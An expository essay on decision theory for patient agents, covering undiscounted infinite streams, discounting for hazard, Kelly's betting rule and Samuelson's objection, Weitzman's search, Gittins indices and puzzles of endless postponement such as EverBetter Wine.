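Rendall's doubts about investment are reasonable for real economies, where growth may run into limits. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) models such an economy, in which very patient agents invest until capital reaches its maximum and then consume at a steady rate. Rendall's point about later generations shows that saving forever is a bad policy by the saver's own standards. But it doesn't determine when the agent whose wealth keeps doubling should stop. That agent can agree that it must spend at some point and still find every date worse than the one after it.

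### Ranking endless streams without discounting

Also in 1965, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion, which compares endless streams without discounting them. One stream is better than another if its running total stays ahead from some date on. A stream of 2 units a year is therefore better than a stream of 1 unit a year, although both add up to infinity.

HET Website claims that if we count every generation equally, no single generation counts. The overtaking criterion is a counterexample. It treats all years alike, in that swapping the payoffs of two years makes no difference. But it ranks a stream of 1 unit a year above one that gives nothing in the first year and 1 unit a year after that, because the first stream's running total is always one unit higher.

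Some pairs of streams remain unranked. The stream 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, … has running totals of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, while the stream 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, … has running totals of 3, 3, 7, 7, 11, 11. The lead changes every year, so neither stream overtakes the other for good.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, reports that there is no satisfactory way to fill these gaps. Suppose a ranking places one stream above another whenever it is better at some dates and worse at none, and reordering finitely many dates doesn't affect the ranking. Mathematicians have proved that such a ranking is either incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory under which certain objects exist even if there is no way to construct them. Gaps needn't matter in practice, though. Shiell notes that in Koopmans's model without population weights, any path the method can't rank is infinitely worse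 than every path it can.

A bigger problem for a patient agent is that there may be no best plan, even when the criterion can compare all of them. If wealth doubles each year, spending in year 11 beats spending in year 10, and waiting another year is always better still. Cai and Nitta show that, under two fairly general conditions, an agent can find the best undiscounted plan by solving the problem for a horizon of T years and letting T grow. But their model limits how large capital can become. If wealth doubles forever, the best T-year plan is to spend everything in year T, and as T grows, these plans approach one in which the agent never spends.

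The overtaking criterion also favours long shots if we apply it to expected utility. Any positive probability of receiving 1 unit a year forever has an expected total that eventually exceeds the safe plan's 100 units.

Ord goes further and gives each endless stream a value in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. A sequence of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal number, so Ord uses a stream's running totals to represent its value. A stream of 1 unit a year has running totals of 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the corresponding infinite number ω. A stream of 2 units a year is worth 2ω, and a stream that pays nothing in the first year and 1 unit a year after that is worth ω − 1. A one-in-a-million chance of the first stream is worth ω / 1,000,000, which is a million times as much as a one-in-a-trillion chance.

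These values also differ between kinds of endless future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that living beings could last forever on a finite supply of energy if they hibernated for longer and longer between active periods of fixed length. They would experience infinitely many years, but these would be spread more and more thinly over time. Ord estimates that such a future might be worth only about log(ω), which is infinitely less than ω. An agent using these values would therefore give up a guaranteed future of Dyson's kind for a one-in-a-googol chance of an endless future in which it was always active.

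Ord lists several limits of his method:

- Some values depend on an arbitrary choice. When running totals keep crossing, the ranking depends on which sets of dates count as decisive, and nobody can fully specify such a choice. Without it, Ord's method ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does.
- Timing matters after all. Moving the stream 1, 2, 3, … back by a year, with a zero at the start, lowers its value by ω. Ord replies that this is unavoidable, because the delayed stream pays 1 unit less at every date.
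- The value of a gamble can depend on how we add it up. For a St. Petersburg game in which each possible toss adds 1 unit of expected utility, adding toss by toss gives ω, and going through the possible prizes in order of size gives about log₂(ω). Either way, the ticket is still worth more than any prize it can pay.
- The method doesn't address problems with infinitely many options, so it doesn't tell an agent when to stop waiting.

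Ord also accepts that his theory is fanatical, because it makes any ordinary positive probability of ω worth more than any finite payoff. He suspects that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that an option can be better without being required. That may help a person who faces sacrifices for future generations, but it is less helpful to an agent pursuing its own ends, since no one is demanding anything of it.

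His proposal does weaken one argument for discounting. If economists discount only to keep their sums finite, they no longer have to.

### Discounting for the risk of ending

A better reason to give later payoffs less weight is that the agent may not be there to receive them. Ramsey left this risk out of his model, but he called wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected. Cai and Nitta quote the economist Nicholas Stern, who accepts uncertainty about existence as a reason to discount but holds that we should treat the welfare of future generations "on a par with our own".

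The hazard rate is the chance per period that the agent or its project ends. If it is a constant h, the chance of lasting t periods is (1 − h)ᵗ, so an agent with no preference about timing will treat later payoffs as if it had a discount factor of 1 − h. The economist Menahem Yaari analysed this effect in 1965 for a consumer with an uncertain lifespan. An agent may also have what economists call pure time preference, which means giving a payoff less weight merely because it comes later. If that preference alone gives a discount factor of d, the agent multiplies a payoff's weight by d(1 − h) for each period of delay.

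Pure time preference is part of what an agent wants, whereas a hazard rate is a fact about the world that the agent can get wrong. The difference also affects how much the agent values making itself safer. With a hazard of 1 percent a year and no time preference, an endless stream of 1 unit a year is worth 100 units, and halving the hazard doubles this to 200. If the agent also has a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the stream is worth about 50 units, and halving the hazard raises this only to about 67.

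Agents rarely know their hazard rate exactly. Suppose an agent thinks a hazard rate of 1 percent a year and one of 0.01 percent a year are equally likely.

| Years from now | Chance of lasting that long | Hazard for the following year, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 67.8% | 0.277% |
| 500 | 47.9% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 45.2% | 0.010% |

The hazard starts at the average of the two rates and falls towards the lower one. If the agent lasts 1,000 years, it almost certainly faced the low hazard all along. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about interest rates in 1998. If we don't know which rate is right, we should average the discount factors and not the rates themselves, and for distant dates the lowest rate accounts for nearly all of that average. (A declining rate of pure time preference is more troublesome. Ramsey noticed that later generations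 would then disagree with earlier ones about the same two dates, and designers of artificial agents face the same problem.)

Ord points out that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate can make the expected duration infinite. Suppose every rate between 0 and 1 percent a year is equally likely. There is a one-in-two chance that the rate is between 0.5 and 1 percent, in which case the agent can expect to last at least 100 years. This adds at least 50 years to its expected duration. There is a one-in-four chance that the rate is between 0.25 and 0.5 percent, in which case it can expect to last at least 200 years, and this adds at least another 50. Each further band has half the probability and twice the duration of the one before, so each adds at least 50 years more, and there are infinitely many bands. This is the St. Petersburg game with years in place of ducats. The agent's expected duration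 is infinite even though it is certain to end eventually, since any rate above zero guarantees that.

An infinite expectation doesn't always make a long shot attractive in practice. Under this uncertainty, the safe plan is worth about 80 units, because the agent may not last the full 100 years. Suppose the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1 unit a year for up to N years, as long as the agent lasts. Very low hazard rates are so improbable here that N would have to be a number with nearly 350,000 digits for the long shot to be better. But if the agent gave even a 1 percent chance to a hazard rate of exactly zero, N would only need to be about 8 billion. Estimates of very small hazards can therefore matter more than anything else, and the agent is likely to have the least evidence for them.

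### What discounting does to long shots

Suppose that no period can yield more than M utility, and that an agent discounts payoffs by a factor d < 1 for each period of delay, whether because of time preference, a known hazard or both. An endless stream is then worth at most M / (1 − d), so a long shot with probability p is worth at most pM / (1 − d). Any safe plan worth more than that is better, however long the long shot's payoff would last. With discounting, a limit on each period's utility also limits the value of the whole outcome, though that limit is very high if the agent is patient enough.

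If the payoff of a single period has no limit, discounting may not stop a long shot. For example, it can fail when payoffs grow faster than the discount factor shrinks them. With a yearly factor of 0.99, the safe plan is worth 63.4 units. Suppose the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a first yearly payment of 1 unit. If the payments grow by 1 percent a year, the long shot is never worth more than 0.01 units, however long the payments last. If they grow by 2 percent, it becomes better than the safe plan once the payments last about 1,370 years.

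Payoffs can also arrive all at once. At the same odds and discount factor, a single prize of about 64 million units next year is enough to beat the safe plan. A prize that arrives in a century has to be about 173 million units, and a large enough prize beats the safe plan after any finite delay. Discounting doesn't make the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game finite either, because 0.99 times an infinite expected utility is still infinite.

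How serious this is depends on what the agent values. Ramsey assumed that economic causes could never give people more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment, and there is plausibly a limit to how much one person can enjoy in a year. But an agent that wants there to be as many happy people as possible, or simply wants money, may have no such limit.

Discounting for a hazard has a further weakness, because a successful long shot might remove the hazard. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference and faces a hazard of 1 percent a year. Its safe plan is again worth 63.4 units. If the long shot's success would make the agent perfectly safe for the next N years, all of those years count in full, and the long shot is better once N exceeds about 63 million. Without the hazard, N would have to exceed 100 million. The hazard therefore makes the long shot more attractive, because it lowers the value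 of the safe plan but not the value of the prize.

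## From 1956: dividing resources among repeated bets and unlikely projects

The agent in the original example has to put everything into one plan. Most agents can divide their resources, and an agent that expects to last a long time can also try again after a failure. It then has to decide whether to take each long shot and how much to put into it.

### The long-run argument

The traditional defence of maximizing expected value is that it does best in the long run. If an agent makes many independent bets of the same size, its average gain per bet will almost certainly be close to the expected gain. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expectation, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides it differently.

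An agent can need a very large number of improbable bets before its average return gets close to the expected value. Suppose a bet costs 1 unit and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 2 million. An agent that makes a million of these bets still has about a 37 percent chance of winning nothing and losing a million units.

The argument fails altogether if the agent reinvests everything. Suppose each bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, and the agent stakes all it has 100 times in a row. Each bet multiplies its expected wealth by 1.02, so the series multiplies it by 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7. But the agent loses everything unless it wins all 100 bets, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰⁰, or roughly 6 in 10³⁰.

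Staking everything on each bet maximizes expected wealth after 100 bets, or after any other fixed number. But an agent that does this forever is certain to lose everything. The savers who kept postponing their spending faced a similar problem, because as their horizon grew longer, their best plan came closer to the worst plan possible.

### Kelly's rule

Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, considered a gambler who stakes the same fraction f of his wealth on every bet. At even odds, W wins and L losses turn a starting wealth of 1 into

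(1 + f)ᵂ × (1 − f)ᴸ

The logarithm of this, divided by the number of bets, is the growth rate per bet. If the gambler wins each bet with probability p, his share of wins will almost certainly approach p, so the growth rate approaches

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. With a 51 percent chance of winning, the gambler should stake 2 percent of his wealth each time. His median wealth then grows by about 2 percent over 100 bets and takes about 3,500 bets to double. This is slow, but if the game never ends, then with probability one he will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

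If a winning bet pays b units for each unit staked, the best fraction is

f = p − (1 − p) / b

For a one-in-a-million chance at odds of 2 million to 1, this comes to about one part in 2 million of the gambler's wealth, even though the bet doubles the stake on average. The formula never gives a fraction above p, so the gambler should bet less than a millionth of his wealth on a one-in-a-million chance, however large the payoff.

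Staking too much is worse than staking too little. In this example, a gambler who stakes more than about two and a half times Kelly's fraction will lose wealth in the long run. If he stakes 1 percent of his wealth on each bet, he has a 99.9 percent chance of losing all of his first 1,000 bets, which would leave him with about 0.004 percent of his starting wealth.

Kelly also considered bets on several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide all his wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. For the 51 percent bet, this means putting 51 percent of his wealth on winning and 49 percent on losing, which has the same effect as staking 2 percent on winning.

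All this assumes that the gambler can choose his stake. Suppose instead that he must stake either half his wealth or nothing on the one-in-a-million chance. If he keeps betting, he will halve his wealth about a million times for each win, so the bets increase his long-run growth rate only if the odds are better than about 2^1,000,000 to 1. That number has about 301,000 digits, but it is finite, so someone who cares only about long-run growth would still accept the bet at high enough odds, as we would expect from Menger's argument about logarithmic utility.

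The rule also depends on knowing the probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 2 million to 1. A gambler who believes his chance of winning is one in a million would stake some money, but he should stake nothing if the chance is really one in 2 million. Few agents can estimate such chances to within a factor of two. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only part of what Kelly's formula recommended, to make errors in his estimates less costly.

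### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson denied that the long run gives everyone a reason to follow Kelly's rule. His objection grew out of an earlier argument about repeated bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he recalls offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on one coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such bets, because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead.

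Samuelson proved that this combination can be inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 tosses he would want to refuse the last one, so 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. A series of 100 bets makes a loss less likely, but it makes the largest possible loss 100 times as big. Samuelson suggested the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, which divide up the risk instead of adding to it.

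As Samuelson warned, the proof doesn't apply to someone who would accept the bet if he were richer. Ross (1999) shows that expected-utility maximizers often have good reason to accept long sequences of favourable bets.

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, made a similar point against Kelly's rule. A gambler who follows the rule maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth at every bet. This is right for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but for other utility functions it can be wrong at every horizon. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011, reprinting a 1979 article), Samuelson grants that the probability that people who follow the rule end up richer than he would approaches one as the number of bets grows, but he would still rather act on his own tastes for risk.

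Cramer's square-root utility illustrates this. With a 51 percent chance of winning, an agent with this utility should stake about 4 percent of its wealth. Over a million bets, staking Kelly's 2 percent multiplies median wealth by nearly 10⁸⁷, while the square-root agent's median wealth barely changes. The square-root agent will almost certainly end up far behind, but it has the higher expected utility because it does so much better in the rare cases where it wins unusually often.

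Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, show how general this is. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) They study an agent that chooses a policy once and then lets its wealth grow or shrink over a long horizon. For a standard family of utility functions that includes the square root, the agent's best policy is the one Kelly would recommend if good and bad luck came at different frequencies from those the agent expects. The square-root agent expects to win 51 percent of its bets but bets as if it will win 52 percent. Its chance of winning at least 52 percent of a million bets is less than one in 10⁸⁵.

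Agents that are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies do the opposite and plan for unusually bad luck. The typical frequencies determine the best policy only under logarithmic utility. Eden and colleagues also describe agents with bounded utility whose policies depend on extremely unlikely histories, so bounding utility isn't a complete remedy. An agent with a long horizon may therefore be acting on tiny probabilities even if nobody has ever offered it an improbable bet with a very large payoff. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it should do so.

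Defenders of Kelly's rule have mostly conceded Samuelson's mathematics. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees that the rule maximizes only logarithmic utility and that it can do badly over any finite period. He reports 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, where each bet had an average profit of 14 percent on the stake. A gambler who started with 1,000 units and followed Kelly's rule had a median final wealth of 17,269, but ended with 18 in the worst simulation. Halving every stake lowered the median to 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145.

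The defenders dispute whether these concessions matter. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who argued that if one portfolio pulls ahead of another and stays ahead forever, it surely does better in the long run. Markowitz added that this doesn't tell an investor with a finite life which portfolio to choose.

Another reply is to abandon expected utility. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (2026) considers gamblers who want to maximize their median final wealth, or some other fixed percentile of it. As the number of bets grows, their best policy approaches Kelly's, so a gambler can have a reason to follow Kelly's rule without having logarithmic utility. But judging prospects by their median ignores what happens in the best 49 percent of cases, which is hard to defend as a general rule. Another approach is to choose whichever option is more likely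 to leave one better off, but Samuelson showed that this can lead someone to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Peters, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, defends the logarithm as a measure of how fast one gambler's wealth grows over time, rather than of what money is worth to him. He complains that people can use an arbitrary utility function to justify reckless behaviour. Some evidence suggests that people adapt to the kind of bet they face. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to it. This evidence about how people choose doesn't answer Samuelson's objection, which was about how they ought to choose.

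Samuelson seems right that rationality doesn't require everyone to follow Kelly's rule. Kelly himself wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune. An agent that wants as many units as possible on a known date makes no mistake by its own standards when it stakes everything each time. Without a known date, it also has to decide when to stop, and one more bet always has a higher expected value than stopping.

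### A game with a biased coin

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017), however, describes people making mistakes that no reasonable utility function can excuse. The 61 players, mostly economics and finance students and young professionals, each received $25 to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin that they were told had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. They could bet as much of their money as they liked on each toss and keep what they had at the end, up to a maximum that turned out to be $250.

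Under Kelly's rule, a player would stake 20 percent of their current money on heads every time. Haghani and Dewey calculate that anyone who consistently staked between 10 and 20 percent had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the maximum payout. Only 21 percent of players reached it, and 28 percent went bust. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss, some of them on tails. Two thirds of all players bet on tails at least once.

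The maximum payout affects how much a player should have staked. Without it, a player who staked 20 percent on each of 300 tosses would have had expected winnings of over $3 million and a median of about $10,500, and someone who cared only about expected money should have staked even more. With a limit of $250, a player who staked everything until the limit came into reach would have needed four wins in a row to get there, a 13 percent chance. The players knew there was a limit but not what it was. Unless they expected it to be enormous, staking everything was a mistake for anyone who wanted more money, whatever their attitude to risk. The experiment provides little evidence about unlikely plans, since none of the players faced one.

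### Which project to try first

An agent can't stake as little as it likes on many unlikely projects. A research project may have a fixed cost, and if several projects address the same problem, the agent may need only one solution. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes such projects as closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals a reward. The agent can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever it likes, but it keeps only the best reward.

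Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. This is the size of a sure reward that would leave the agent indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box in the hope of something better. The agent should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once it has found a reward higher than every remaining reservation price. If a box costs c and contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is

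z = (pR − c) / p = R − c / p

Take two projects:

| Project | Cost | Chance of success | Reward | Worth on its own | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| B | 20 | 90% | 100 | 70 | 77.8 |

If the agent could try only one project, it should choose B. If it can try both, it should start with A:

- A first: −50 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 70 = 113
- B first: −20 + 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 50 = 111

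In the second line, 140 is the value of trying A with a reward of 100 already in hand: −50 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100. The agent will try A in either order, because A is worth trying even after B succeeds. Starting with A gives the agent a 10 percent chance of not having to pay 20 for B, which accounts for the difference of 2.

Weitzman concludes that projects with a low probability of a high payoff are prime candidates to investigate early. Suppose two boxes each cost 1 unit to open. Box A has a one-in-a-million chance of containing 2 million units, and box B certainly contains 1,000. Box A's expected profit is only 1 unit, compared with 999 for box B, but the agent should open box A first because its reservation price is 1 million and box B's is 999.

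The agent spends 1 unit to find out whether it has been very lucky and can still open the safe box if it hasn't, so this isn't fanatical. In the original example, by contrast, the long shot uses up the whole stock, so the agent can open only one box. Weitzman points out that his rule can fail when the agent can't open all the boxes. It can also fail if the rewards depend on one another or the agent is risk-averse. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, finds that the best order and stopping time can change if the agent may take a box without looking inside.

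Weitzman's method also covers projects that could end all later ones. He imagines a gold-mining machine that may break down after each mine. It should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. Suppose one mine holds 100 units of gold and has a 1 percent risk, and another holds 1,000 and has a 50 percent risk. Starting with the smaller mine yields an expected 100 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,090 units, compared with 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 1,050 for starting with the larger. So an agent that can do both should try a long shot that puts little at risk early and leave a dangerous one until late.

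### Learning while earning

In Weitzman's model, the agent collects its reward only when it stops searching. In what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the agent works on one project at a time and receives a payoff each period, which also helps it estimate how good the project is. For example, a doctor choosing among new treatments wants each patient to recover and also learns from each one.

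In the 1970s the statisticians John Gittins and David Jones found that the agent can give each project a number, now called the Gittins index, and always work on the project with the highest one. This strategy is optimal if the projects are independent, the agent applies the same discount factor every period, and a project changes only while the agent is working on it. The index is the sure payment per period that would be as attractive as the project, if the agent could switch to the payment at any time.

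For example, suppose that a coin pays 1 unit for each head and that every possible bias is equally likely. An agent that had to stick with this coin would value it at 0.5 per toss. The option to quit makes it worth more, because the agent can keep tossing a good coin and abandon a bad one. *Gittens Index* (2019) quotes values from Gittins's 1979 tables for a discount factor of 0.75, and later tables cover a factor of 0.9. (The tables list an untried coin of this kind as having one win and one loss.)

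| What the agent has seen | Estimated chance of heads | Index at 0.75 | Index at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| One head | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| One tail | 0.333 | 0.426 | 0.500 |

The more patient agent values every coin more highly, since it has longer to benefit from what it learns. After one tail, the coin's estimated chance of heads is only a third, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it is still as good as a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 per toss.

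*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) shows that, for projects with normally distributed payoffs, as the discount factor approaches 1, the index approaches the percentile of the agent's estimate that matches that factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values a project at roughly the 99th percentile of what its average payoff might be. A very patient agent therefore values each untried project near the top of the plausible range for its average payoff.

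A simple long shot shows how far this goes. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of paying R units every year forever and otherwise never pays anything, and that one year's work reveals which it is. With a discount factor of d, its index is

0.000001 × R / (1 − d + 0.000001 × d)

This is about R / 10,000 at a factor of 0.99, R / 2 at 0.999999, and 0.99 × R at 0.99999999. An agent with a factor of 0.999999 and a safe project that pays 1 unit a year should try the long shot if R is more than about 2. It gives up only one year's payoff and can return to the safe project afterwards.

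### Searching through every program

An agent may face infinitely many possible projects and have no idea which one will work. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to divide time among them when the projects are computer programs and the agent can quickly check any proposed solution. Factoring a large number is one such problem, because the agent can check the proposed factors by multiplying them together.

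Levin's method, known as universal search, gives every program a share of the available time that halves with each extra bit of length. One version works in rounds. In round k, the agent runs every program of up to k bits, giving a program of n bits 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ steps. It uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so a whole round takes at most 2ᵏ steps. If some program of n bits can solve the problem in t steps, the agent finds a solution in fewer than 4 × 2ⁿ × t steps, not counting the time it spends on checking.

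For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about 4 billion steps. For a 1,000-bit program, the factor 2ˡ alone is about 10³⁰¹. However, that factor depends only on the program's length, not on the problem's difficulty. On a long enough series of increasingly hard problems, the method is therefore slower than the best program by at most a fixed factor, even though the agent never knew which program was best.

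The shares resemble Kelly's bets. If the agent thinks each extra bit halves a program's chance of being the right one, it gives each program a share of its time in proportion to that chance. Every program therefore gets some time, but none gets all of it, however impressive its results would be. The method relies on having more time to spend in every round, so it does little to help an agent that must divide a fixed amount of resources.

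### When success becomes certain

An agent that can keep trying forever may hope to succeed eventually, even if each attempt is very unlikely to work. Whether it can be sure of this depends on how its chances change. If the attempts are independent and have chances p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the probability that they all fail is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If every chance is below 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite.

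| Chance at each attempt | Sum | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in a million | infinite | 100% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | infinite | 100% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, … | about 0.64 | 50% |
| 1 in a million, halving each time | 2 in a million | about 2 in a million |

A constant chance of one in a million is therefore enough, but a chance that halves at each attempt isn't, even with infinitely many attempts. (Anyone who treats one-in-a-million chances as zero has to explain why a long series of them shouldn't count as zero too.)

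A project that is certain to succeed eventually can still be a bad investment. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, the agent needs a million attempts on average, so if each attempt uses 1 unit of resources, a prize of 500,000 units isn't worth pursuing. In the second row of the table, eventual success is certain but the expected number of attempts is infinite, because the chance of still having failed after n attempts is 1 / (n + 1).

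The agent also needs enough resources for all those attempts. Suppose each unit it spends buys a one-in-a-million chance of success, and it has 1,000 units and no income. It could make them last forever by spending 1 percent of what remains each year, but its chance of ever succeeding would still be at most 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 percent. If it lasted forever and had an income of even 1 unit a year to spend on attempts, it would be certain to succeed. But with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, an agent that makes one such attempt a year has only about one chance in 10,000 of succeeding before it comes to an end.

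Failures can also be evidence that the project is impossible. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working and that no attempt can work. Its first attempt then has a one-in-2-million chance of success. After 3 million failures, the agent should be about 95 percent confident that the project is impossible, and the next attempt has only about a one-in-21-million chance. Even if the agent never gives up, its overall chance of success is one half.

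## From 1983: decisions in which waiting always looks better

An agent that already has something valuable can lose it by waiting for something better. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes his question: "When should we drink it?"

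### Why there is no best date

Suppose the wine is worth t units if the agent drinks it in year t, and nothing can happen to the agent or the bottle. Drinking it in any year is then worse than drinking it a year later, as with the agent that kept postponing its safe plan, but never drinking it is worst of all. Koopmans's postponed splurge had the same structure, and researchers who study artificial agents later discussed a similar failure as the procrastination paradox.

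A ceiling on utility doesn't solve this. Suppose the wine is worth 0.5 units this year, 0.75 next year and 0.875 the year after, with each year's wait closing half the remaining gap to 1. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* uses these numbers to show that an agent can wait forever even if its utility can't exceed 1. The ceiling does mean that an agent loses little by stopping in the tenth year, when the wine is worth 99.9 percent of the limit.

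Pollock later argued that agents in complicated environments shouldn't look for the best plan at all. In an example from Pollock's *Against Optimality*, a robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and office 1 is easier to reach. Delivering it to office 1 is better than delivering it to office 2, but delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than either. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still. An agent can nearly always add another useful step, so nearly every plan has a better alternative. The exception is a plan for the rest of the agent's existence, which no real agent could write. If such a plan described situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties, it would need instructions for about 10⁹⁰ situations.

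Pollock instead proposes that the agent keep a master plan of everything it currently intends to do, and make any change that raises the plan's expected value. When the time comes to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far.

This doesn't work well for the wine. Moving the date from year 10 to year 11 raises the plan's value, and so does every later postponement. An agent that notices this each year never drinks, while one that is too slow to notice drinks in year 10 and does better. Pollock's robot lacks a best plan because it can only plan a little at a time, but in the wine case even an agent with unlimited computing power lacks one.

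### Waiting when the bottle might break

Now suppose the bottle has a 1 percent chance of breaking each year. The table compares a wine that gains 1 unit of value a year with one that starts at 1 unit and gains 3 percent a year.

| Planned year | Chance the bottle survives | Expected value, gaining 1 unit a year | Expected value, gaining 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 1.2 |
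| 100 | 37% | 36.6 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 13% | 26.8 | 49.5 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 3.3 | 17,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 0.04 | 297 million |

If the wine gains 1 unit a year, the best date is year 100. Waiting another year always offers 1 more unit, but it risks 1 percent of what the wine is already worth. That is 0.1 units in year 10 and 2 units in year 200. (In yearly steps, year 99 is exactly as good as year 100.)

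*An optimal stopping paradox*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, mistakenly claims that an agent in this position would wait forever. Its example is a company that grows by a constant amount and has a constant chance of shutting down. The post argues that the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who waits at first will always wait. But the owner has more to lose each year, so the problem changes. Under the post's own formula, the plan with the highest value is to sell at 1 divided by the hazard rate, which is year 100 here. The post treats selling then as sticking to an old decision that no longer makes sense, but an owner who redoes the calculation in year 100 will still want to sell.

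But the agent needs to know the hazard rate. Suppose it thinks every constant rate between 0 and 1 percent a year is equally likely, as in Ord's example. Each year the bottle survives is evidence that the rate is low. The plan to drink in year 100 is worth about 63 units, and the plan to drink in year 1,000 is worth 99.9. Later dates are always slightly better, although none is worth 100, so an agent with this uncertainty would wait forever.

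Waiting also always looks better if the wine gains 3 percent a year and the hazard is known to be 1 percent. Each year of delay multiplies the plan's expected value by 1.03 × 0.99, or about 1.02. A plan to drink in year 1,375 has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, but its expected value is about 450 billion times that of drinking immediately. The agent reaches these odds through 1,375 separate risks of 1 percent, each of which looks reasonable. If it always waits, the bottle is certain to break eventually.

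A game in *The Number Choosing Game*, another LessWrong post, leads to the same result faster. A player starts with 100 units and can keep tossing a coin, which triples the total on heads and wipes it out on tails. A plan to toss 20 times has an expected value of about 333,000 units but only about a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the player with anything.

A ceiling on utility is more useful here than it was without the risk. If the wine's value has a limit, its expected value falls toward zero at later dates as the bottle becomes less likely to survive, so some date must be best. For a wine that gains 3 percent a year until it reaches 1,000 units, that date is year 234. Discounting also works, and a yearly discount factor of 0.98 would be enough to make the agent drink at once.

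### Gaining at every step and ending with nothing

*An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (Barrett and Arntzenius, 1999) describes an agent that does badly by always taking the larger profit. A bank has an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the nth choice, the agent can either take one bill from the top of the stack, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills and hand back the lowest-numbered bill it holds, which the bank destroys.

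An agent that always takes the larger number does very well at first:

- At the first choice it takes bills 1 to 4, loses bill 1 and has 3 left.
- At the second it takes bills 5 to 12, loses bill 2 and has 10.
- At the third it takes bills 13 to 28, loses bill 3 and has 25.

Now suppose the agent makes infinitely many choices within an hour, each taking half as long as the one before. At the end of the hour it has nothing, because the bank destroyed bill 1 at the first choice, bill 2 at the second, and so on for every bill in the stack. An agent that took a single bill each time would have the entire stack.

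Myron Pulier and Mark Machina tried to explain the puzzle away in 2000. *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) replies that they misunderstood how it works and, more generally, what happens when someone completes infinitely many tasks. But even if the mathematics is right, the puzzle needn't worry an agent that makes one choice a year forever. That agent never finishes choosing, and on every date it is richer for having taken the larger number. It loses only if it can't spend any of the money until the choices are over.

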